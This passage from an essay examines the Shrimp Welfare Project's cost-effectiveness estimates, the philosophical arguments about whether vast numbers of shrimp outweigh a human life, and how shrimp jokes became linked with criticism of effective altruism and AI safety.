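| Rethink Priorities' pain weights | 0.49 | 49 times |
| Those pain weights, one year and a range of 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.16 times |

No single change puts GiveWell's charities ahead, but the last three together do. None of them seems unreasonable. One year may be too pessimistic, and Grilo has since guessed 7.5 years. But some producers would probably have bought machines soon anyway, to satisfy supermarkets.

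Grilo values saving a child's life at 51 DALYs, a figure he attributes to GiveWell's weights. The estimate of 0.0426 DALYs per shrimp therefore implies that giving about 1,200 shrimp a better death would do as much good as saving one child. Anyone who finds this incredible has to reject at least one of the inputs, and the weight for excruciating pain is probably the easiest to reject.

Henry Howard, another commenter, objected that chaining together guesses like these produces a result no better than "I have no idea". Grilo answered that donors should go by the expected value, and that a charity can be worth funding even if it may achieve nothing. He is right in principle, but the expected value here depends on weights that can differ by a factor of hundreds between reasonable people, so the calculation is a poor basis for ranking shrimp against people.

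By late 2025 Grilo no longer knew whether stunning shrimp does more good than harm. In *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?*, Grilo (2025) considers what happens if stunning makes shrimp slightly more expensive and some buyers switch to farmed fish. Producing the fish takes a different amount of land, which changes how many ants, termites, mites and worms live in the soil. He calculates that soil ants and termites outnumber farmed shrimp by about 652,000 to one, and that the effect on soil animals exceeds the benefit to shrimp if more than 0.0374% of the affected consumption switches to fish. He is unsure about the overall effect because he can't say whether the soil animals' lives are good or bad.

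He has the same doubt about GiveWell's charities, so the doubt is no reason to prefer them. It does suggest that something is wrong with the method, because the multiplication that ranked shrimp above people also ranks mites above shrimp. After a commenter questioned his precision, Grilo agreed in January 2026 that he had underestimated how uncertain comparisons between species are. In the discussion of *The Shrimp Bet*, he estimates that SWP benefits shrimp between 0.00167 and 1,670 times as much as GiveWell's charities benefit people, leaving soil animals aside.

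### Infinitely many shrimp against one person

Many people think that humans come first. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a moderate preference for humans doesn't change the answer. If a shrimp's agony counts for a hundredth as much as equally intense human agony, then on his figures a dollar still does as much good as making about 40 human deaths painless. A moderate preference might be enough to reject the argument on the lower estimates in the table, but anyone who rejects it whatever the numbers has to hold that no amount of shrimp suffering outweighs a human life.

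The philosophy blogger Flo Bacus attacked that view in *Yes, you should save 10^100 shrimp instead of one human*, the essay that started the argument over vast numbers of shrimp. She begins with a drive of a few miles to buy sweets, which nearly everyone thinks is permissible even though it carries a tiny risk of killing a stranger. If shrimp are sentient, she says, nearly everyone should also agree to give up the sweets to save 10^10 shrimp from ten minutes of torture. She concludes that one should make the same drive to save the shrimp.

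She then imagines an immortal who faces this choice once every eon. Each trip is right, but over enough trips a death becomes almost certain, and the immortal will then have traded a human life for an enormous but finite number of shrimp. Bacus later added that the essay has "nothing to do with shrimp welfare". Her subject was people's failure to respond to differences in scale, and she doesn't think it would be permissible to kill someone to save the shrimp.

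Bentham's Bulldog defended her in *It's Better To Save Infinite Shrimp From Torture Than To Save One Person* and added arguments of his own. Saving a 40-year-old might give them 50 more years, or about 1.6 trillion milliseconds. He argues that sparing a vast number of shrimp from torture would be better than giving the person any one of those milliseconds. Making that choice for every millisecond means choosing the shrimp over the person's life.

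Both arguments assume that if each of several choices is right on its own, making all of them is right too. Some philosophers reject this. John Taurek argued in 1977 that five deaths are not worse than one, since no one suffers all five, and that a person with enough medicine to save either the five or the one should toss a coin. In *Consider the shrimp* (2025), an episode of the podcast Unexplainable, Dylan Matthews discusses Taurek's paper and Derek Parfit's reply that more people count for more because each of them counts for one. *Separateness of Persons*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes the less extreme view that we should help whoever is worst off instead of summing everyone's interests.

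One commenter proposed a cap, under which any number of shrimp together would count for at most five years of healthy human life. Another view gives each shrimp an infinitely small value. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this view is coherent but points out that it would allow torturing any number of shrimp to give a person one more second of life. A cap has a similar problem, because once enough shrimp are suffering, torturing another billion makes almost no difference. Adding up welfare also has awkward results. A commenter noted that if there is any chance that electrons suffer, infinitely many of them also outweigh a person.

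I don't expect either side to give way over cases like these, and donors don't need them to. The arguments show at most that some number of shrimp outweighs a human life, not what that number is. Bentham's Bulldog ends by noting that $5,000, roughly the cost of saving a human life, spares about 75 million shrimp, and guesses that the number needed to outweigh a human life is "probably less" than that. The guess depends on the same welfare ranges and pain weights as Grilo's estimate.

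SWP avoids weighing shrimp against a human life. Its communications director, Robin Goist, told Wennerberg in *Who Cares About the Shrimp?* that this "is not really the argument that we are making". Jiménez Zorrilla told Matthews that he and Boddy once tried the comparison but dropped it after five minutes as irrelevant, because they only had to decide whether shrimp were worth some people's time.

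### Stone's three arguments

Lyman Stone, a demographer who campaigns for higher birth rates, is probably the most persistent critic of shrimp welfare. In 2025 he argued in *Three More Reasons Shrimp Must Die* that concern for animals is anti-human, that its advocates are insincere, and that charity has better uses. FarmKind, a fundraising platform for farm animal charities, arranged for him to debate the philosopher Jeff Sebo that November, with Peter Singer moderating, according to FarmKind's *About International Shrimpact Day*.

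The charge of anti-humanism rests on a calculation. People now eat more animal protein than in 1800, and they get it from smaller animals in worse conditions. Stone estimates that if those animals suffer as much as advocates claim, their suffering has cancelled about half of the gain in human welfare since 1800, or all of it if losses of wildlife are also counted. He concludes that consistent advocates should want far fewer humans. The strongest form of the argument is that weights high enough to make SWP the best charity also imply that modern history has been a near-disaster, and that it is more sensible to give up the weights.

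This counts against accepting high weights. But the policy doesn't follow from the historical claim, because people could keep their gains and eat plants, or farm animals less cruelly. The historical claim could also be unwelcome and still be true. And a person can give shrimp a weight far too low to change anyone's view of history and still think stunning them is worth a penny.

As evidence that advocates are insincere, Stone says that most of them don't draw these conclusions and that writing about animals wins attention and status. He also speculates that the two companies that make shrimp stunners might be funding the campaign for their product, but he offers no evidence of this and acknowledges that SWP's staff costs are low. A more careful version of his argument would be that people should discount beliefs that demand little of their holders and bring them rewards. But advocates' motives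 have no bearing on whether shrimp feel pain, and many effective altruists do make sacrifices. Wennerberg cites a 2019 survey in which 46% of them were vegetarian or vegan, compared with about 5% of Americans.

Stone's remaining argument is that even if shrimp have some value, money spent on them can't be spent on AIDS, malaria or hunger. This is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on shrimp having no value. The benefits to people are also much better established than the benefits to shrimp. Stone buys cage-free eggs because he thinks how people treat animals shapes how they treat one another, but he doubts that passing a current through shrimp teaches anyone compassion.

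### What the money would otherwise do

Bentham's Bulldog agrees that the case for other charities may be the most serious objection. His reply deals mainly with longtermist organisations, which try to improve the distant future. He finds it intuitively better to give 4,000 people painless deaths than to give such an organisation a dollar, and adds that helping shrimp now might stop shrimp farming from spreading to other planets. The comparison with 4,000 people assumes the high estimates that critics dispute. The point about other planets is the sort of speculation that makes people suspicious of arguments based on large numbers and small probabilities.

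Shrimp charities also compete for donations with charities for other animals. Ball (2025), in *Science, Suffering, and Shrimp*, complains that advocates for shrimp raised more in a few months than One Step for Animals, a group that works on chickens, had received in over 11 years. This shows that appeals for shrimp attract donors, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to chickens, and a commenter on *The Shrimp Bet* points out that funders still give far more to help mammals, birds and fish. The case for chickens is still strong, because their suffering is better established. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's first essay also observed that chicken campaigns come out ahead of SWP in Grilo's comparison if excruciating pain gets a lower weight.

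SWP has been taking in much more than it spends, so an extra dollar may sit in its reserves for some time before it pays for a stunner. In the thought experiment, however, the 1,500 shrimp are about to die, so the dollar has to go into the machine immediately.

### A donor who still eats shrimp

The commentator Richard Hanania read Bentham's Bulldog's essay and gave SWP $1,000. He believes every ethical argument for veganism is correct, but he wants a diet high in lean protein and eats roughly 40 shrimp a week, or 2,080 a year. At 1,500 shrimp per dollar, his donation covers 1.5 million in its first year, and he considers himself "more than even" with the shrimp. He calls pure utilitarianism madness, because it can always demand more, and regards an occasional $1,000 donation as a good compromise.

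On SWP's figures, a $1.39 donation would pay to stun as many shrimp as Hanania eats in a year. If only the number of shrimp helped matters, giving up shrimp would achieve very little compared with the donation. But the donation improves the last minutes of shrimp that farms would have killed anyway, while his diet pays for more shrimp to be raised in crowded ponds and killed. Wennerberg objects that this kind of offsetting lets people with money settle a moral debt without reconsidering how they treat animals. Hanania writes that a tank of live shrimp in a Korean market used to make him sad, and that he can now walk past it with "a knowing nod".

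## How shrimp became a joke about effective altruists and AI safety

Critics were mocking effective altruists and AI safety together before shrimp welfare became well known. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruists. One of them was the founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for faster technological and AI progress whose name parodies effective altruism. He posts as Beff Jezos, and Fortune (2023) quotes him predicting that "no one will trust EAs and Doomers ever again". "Doomers" is a hostile name for people who think AI may cause a catastrophe. Earlier that month a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest donors, of fraud. Torenberg writes in *Reconciling Effective Altruism and E/acc* that Bankman-Fried's downfall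 and the OpenAI affair made the movement "the butt of all jokes".

Shrimp came up in the quarrel a few weeks later, in December 2023, when rationalists, members of an online community interested in clear reasoning and the dangers of AI, were arguing about whether Jezos wanted machines to replace humanity. One of them said a friend thought that anyone who took "shrimp utility maximization" seriously had already given up the idea that humans are special. The friend, who belonged to neither movement, meant the phrase as a jibe at effective altruists' inconsistency, not as an argument that AI is safe.

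### Jokes by effective altruists

Some of the most elaborate shrimp jokes came from supporters of shrimp welfare. On 1 April 2024 the group Impactful Animal Advocacy announced that it was becoming "Shrimpactful Animal Advocacy". *Announcement* (Hive, Boddy and colleagues, 2024) also proposed new names for other organisations, including "Reshrimp Priorities" and "GiveWelltoShrimp". Aaron Boddy, one of the authors, co-founded SWP, which was to become "Shrimp Shrimp Shrimp".

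The readers who joined in soon began joking about AI. One suggested "Supershrimp" as a book title, after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and another promised to forecast "the shrimp singularity". A third proposed a "Shrimp of Humanity Institute", after the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival. When the real institute closed later that month, he added that its legacy lived on in "longshrimpism organizations".

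A later parody, *Introducing the Welfare Shrimp Project*, reverses the charity's aim by using shrimp to cheer up humans. It argues that if each of the 25 trillion shrimp caught in a year made one person happy, there would be 25 trillion happy people, far more than the number alive. Wollen instead mocks the critics by imitating a hostile newspaper article. The article describes effective altruists who consider all utility interchangeable unless a sandwich contains shrimp, in which case a jury of GPT-5s sentences the eater to be frozen. Both parodies rely on readers knowing the arguments well.

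### From Twitter to television

Shrimp welfare reached a larger audience in November 2024, when Bentham's Bulldog called the Shrimp Welfare Project the best charity. He complains in *Rebutting Every Objection To Giving To The Shrimp Welfare Project* (2024) that people on Twitter and the technology forum Hacker News mostly responded by "pointing and sputtering". He also says that readers gave enough to help about half a billion shrimp, which would take about $25,000 at his figure of 20,000 shrimp per additional dollar.

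The essay also led to the joke's biggest television appearance, in a May 2025 segment of *The Daily Show*, an American satirical news programme. Its producers found SWP through one of Bentham's Bulldog's posts and contacted the charity. The comedian Ronny Chieng interviewed Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla, SWP's other founder. When Jiménez Zorrilla explained that the shrimp would still die, only less painfully, Chieng asked, "How did you make this even stupider?"

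A viewer on the Effective Altruism Forum took the objection in that punchline seriously, arguing that a shrimp would rather have its life saved than its death improved. It probably would, if it could have preferences. But nobody has shown that a dollar can save 1,500 farmed shrimp from slaughter, so a donor who funds better deaths isn't giving up the chance to save those lives.

Effective altruists on the forum generally liked the segment. One noted that it had 418,000 views on YouTube and found no other video taking shrimp welfare seriously that had more than 5,000. Others doubted that it would raise much money, since it presented the cause as less crazy than it sounds but didn't present it as important. Jiménez Zorrilla said that fundraising had not been the main purpose. SWP had made most of its progress through British and European retailers, and he wanted a way to reach American ones.

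The argument about 10^100 shrimp followed in July. The X post advertising Flo Bacus's essay had over three million views within two days but only about 900 likes, according to Know Your Meme's *Yes, You Should Save 10^100 Shrimp* (2025). A reply linking to a philosophy article called "Should We Sacrifice the Utilitarians First?" got over 20,000 likes in a day. Another user pointed out that the observable universe contains fewer than 10^100 atoms, and said 10^100 shrimp would therefore be a plague that humanity had a duty to destroy.

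Tim Blais, a critic posting as @MasterTimBlais, had a better reply. Bacus starts from the intuition that saving 10^10 shrimp is worth giving up a bag of sweets, and concludes that enough shrimp outweigh a person. Blais reasons in the opposite direction, concluding that the sweets outweigh the shrimp because a person outweighs any number of them. Neither argument is illogical, so ridicule can't settle their disagreement about which intuition to give up.

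By the end of 2025 the charity's supporters were using the joke to raise money. FarmKind ran International Shrimpact Day on 25 November, which began a week-long mock war with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. More than 30 bloggers were to write for "Team Shrimp" and about ten for "Team Human". The appeal aimed to raise $100,000, according to FarmKind's *International Shrimpact Day™*, and a donor offered $50,000 in matching funds. The organisers scheduled a comic debate, in addition to Lyman Stone's with Jeff Sebo, on whether giving to GiveDirectly instead of SWP was "a chump move". Bentham's Bulldog was to argue that it was, against Jeff Maurer, a former writer for the comedian John Oliver.

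Much of the response was hostile. Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist, described it as "mockery and rage" and named the technology writer Mike Solana among those who joined in. In the quarrel over AI, Solana had defended e/acc as a funny meme in December 2023 and said that effective altruism increasingly looked like a cult. He is therefore a plausible link between mockery of shrimp welfare and mockery of AI safety, but his remarks don't show that he used shrimp to argue against AI safety.

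### Who connects shrimp with AI safety

There are few written examples of e/acc或TPOT accounts using shrimp to mock AI safety. TPOT ("this part of Twitter") is a loose network of accounts that overlaps with the rationalists and often teases them. Know Your Meme's *TPOT / PostRat* associates the network with the rationalist site LessWrong, among other blogs, so its members would know the material. But none of the July 2025 posts that Know Your Meme describes mentions AI. The joke may be more common in replies and private chats than in citable sources, and it would be unfair to attribute it to either group as a whole.

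The clearest published example comes from newspaper columnist Orlowski (2026), whose *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* attacks Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, for its ties to effective altruism. His immediate target is Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should behave, which he thinks treats a chatbot as a new form of life. He presents concern for shrimp as an early sign of a philosophy that downgrades humans, then moves on to concern for future generations, which he considers "far darker", and to "AI doom-mongering". The shrimp example helps him make all these concerns look like the same mistake about who matters.

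Other critics attack the movement's use of money to influence AI. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few rich effective altruists. He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work Orlowski also relies on.

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 gave these critics more to attack. The company reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that billions of dollars could go to philanthropy. Two hostile essays appeared the next day, though neither leads with shrimp. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects to a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive, guessed that an adult's death was two or three times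 worse than an infant's. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, suggests that utilitarians easily convince themselves that their own luxuries serve the general good.

### Do shrimp discredit the forecasts?

People who make the joke rarely spell out what it is supposed to prove about AI. One version would run like this:

1. Effective altruists reach their conclusions by a particular method of estimating and comparing.
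2. That method recommends giving money to shrimp, which is absurd.
3. A method that recommends absurd things is unsound.
4. So effective altruists' forecasts about AI are unsound too.

Defenders of shrimp welfare reject the second step, and calling the conclusion absurd doesn't identify a mistake in the argument for it. But the inference would fail even if they were wrong about shrimp, because the AI forecasts rest on different premises. The case for SWP depends on claims about what shrimp feel, how strongly they feel it, and whether many small harms add up to a large one. The worry about AI is that companies may build systems more capable than people, that these systems may pursue goals nobody wanted, and that people may then be unable to stop them. Someone who thinks shrimp feel nothing can believe all of this, and can object to an AI that kills their children without being a utilitarian.

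Many people with no obvious stake in effective altruism also worry about AI risk. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Alexander uses the survey to answer a different accusation, that AI companies invented the danger to promote themselves, but it is relevant here because probably only a small share of such a large group belong to the movement.

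Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning and now campaign to raise awareness of the dangers of AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the award, isn't worried. Two of Alexander's other examples, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, are less independent, since both have long had ties to effective altruists or rationalists.

The survey weakens the idea that worry about AI is a by-product of strange views about animals. It can't show that the forecasts are right, because people who build AI systems have no proven skill at predicting what such systems will do to society. Orlowski's own history also weakens the idea, since he notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the danger, took an interest in it several years before effective altruism existed. Orlowski's main objection to the forecasts, that superintelligence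 is hypothetical and may never arrive, is also unrelated to shrimp.

A more modest version of the inference has some merit. Most people can't check technical arguments about AI, so they have to judge the people making them, and someone's bad judgement on one subject is some evidence about their judgement on another. That evidence is weak when other experts have reached the same view independently, but stronger when a claim comes almost entirely from effective altruists. One example is a calculation that a dollar spent on AI safety does more good than one spent on malaria, which ranks causes by the same method that favours shrimp.

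### Should people who care about shrimp shape AI policy?

Orlowski's complaint is less about forecasting than about loyalty, and the argument behind it is roughly this:

1. People with power over AI should put humans first.
2. Effective altruists would let humans lose out if enough shrimp were at stake.
3. So effective altruists should not have power over AI.

The second premise describes some effective altruists, such as Bacus, at least in thought experiments. But others give to health charities and have no interest in shrimp, and SWP avoids the comparison. The premise also fits badly with AI safety work, which mainly aims to keep humans alive and in control. Fear that effective altruists will sacrifice people is therefore an odd reason for voters to oppose their efforts to prevent human extinction.

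Shultz also calls it "unbecoming" to put numbers on human lives at all. But Amodei was choosing between treating tuberculosis in adults and vaccinating children, and anyone with a limited budget makes such choices whether or not they write down a number. Health services routinely make similar comparisons.

Loyalty is still a fair question when it concerns what an AI system learns to value. Anthropic decides how Claude should weigh different interests, and the millions of people who use Claude have good reason to ask whether the company thinks that animals, or Claude itself, can have claims that compete with theirs. Sebo, who took the side of the shrimp against Stone, studies who deserves moral consideration "from insects to AI", according to FarmKind, so critics have some basis for connecting animal welfare with AI. But the way to answer the question is to examine what Anthropic tells its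 models to do, and developers who care nothing for shrimp should face the same scrutiny.

### Doubtful probabilities and vast stakes

The most serious comparison concerns the arithmetic:

1. A tiny or unknown probability, multiplied by a large enough stake, can justify anything.
2. The cases for shrimp and for AI safety both depend on such a multiplication.
3. So neither should persuade anyone.

Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward.

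Readers of a reply by Bentham's Bulldog to his critics argued over whether shrimp fit this description. Henry Howard said that the same reasoning would make every human pursuit irrelevant beside the suffering of mites and nematodes. Aidan Alexander answered that the problem is how uncertain people are about a probability, not how low it is, and he considered the case for stunning shrimp much less uncertain than anything one could invent about mites. Nick Laing agreed that the two cases were very different, but found it "not unreasonable" to see shrimp as something like a mugging.

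Many advocates of AI safety don't think the probability of catastrophe is small. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%, Christiano has spoken of even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level, and Kokotajlo says about 80%. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, not counting anyone yet to be born. These estimates are personal judgements and could be badly wrong. Critics should dispute them by arguing that the danger is less likely, since large stakes alone don't make an argument a Pascal's mugging.

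The comparison is fairer when applied to what a donation achieves. Even if the danger from AI is 10%, nobody knows how much an extra dollar of research reduces it, and the reduction must be minute. Estimating the good that dollar does therefore means multiplying a very small and poorly known number by an enormous one. With shrimp, the doubt is mostly about what a shrimp would have felt without stunning, which people can't measure, though they can count the shrimp that go through a stunner. Someone could reasonably fund one cause and reject the other, depending on which sort of doubt bothers them more.

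Some people accept that shrimp welfare and AI safety share a way of thinking and see nothing wrong with it. Bentham's Bulldog, the best-known of them to advocate for shrimp, applies expected value to both causes and favours shrimp over longtermist organisations, many of which work on AI. His ranking counts against the view that the method exists to justify spending on AI.

### The place of humans in e/acc

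Accusing effective altruists of disloyalty to humans is awkward for e/acc, because its manifesto declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The manifesto also describes Jezos and some others as post-humanists, and calls it anthropocentric to insist that humans, even enhanced ones, must remain at the centre of the future. Jezos doesn't say that consciousness is worthless, and he expects conscious machines to out-compete unconscious ones, so that whatever replaces humans would still have experiences. Many people who use the e/acc label wouldn't go this far. By one rough estimate from late 2023, only about 15% of those who use it accepted a future without humans.

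The friend whose remark about shrimp circulated that December thought this made the two movements closer than either admitted. The friend reasoned that if humans aren't special and the aim is to maximise welfare, effective altruists should not mind if conscious AI takes over.

That doesn't follow, because saying that a shrimp's pain matters doesn't make human deaths matter less. A utilitarian can oppose human extinction because it would kill billions of people who want to live, and may also doubt that the machines would be conscious or happy. The manifesto offers an evolutionary argument that they would be conscious, but readers in the same discussion complained that it had no evidence. The movements therefore disagree mainly about what uncontrolled AI development would lead to, and views on shrimp make little difference to that disagreement.

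### Whether the publicity helps

Supporters of shrimp welfare disagree about whether to welcome the attention. Hsiung suggested, half-jokingly, that the Shrimpact fundraiser could be the biggest publicity mistake animal rights activists had ever made. In the same post he promised the campaign $100, urged readers to give, and argued that its real fault was excessive caution. The campaign dealt with a few farming practices but ignored the tens of trillions of wild shrimp that he said trawlers catch each year, and it did not address whether shrimp can feel joy.

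Bentham's Bulldog replied that the campaign was "controversial in the right way" because it made people think about the moral status of shrimp. He granted that some people had mocked it, but said that any movement for animals annoys people. He also pointed to the campaign's fairly friendly treatment on *The Daily Show*.

He is probably right about SWP itself. His first essay attracted donors and television producers despite the mockery, and British supermarkets kept adopting shrimp policies while the jokes spread. The supermarket policies are weaker evidence than the donations, since the supermarkets were responding more to campaigners and to one another than to arguments on Substack.

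Hsiung quotes a commenter who said that nothing had turned them against effective altruists more than shrimp welfare. If many people feel that way, the campaign for shrimp could make it harder for effective altruists who work on AI to be taken seriously, including those who have never donated to shrimp welfare, even if the charity gains donors.
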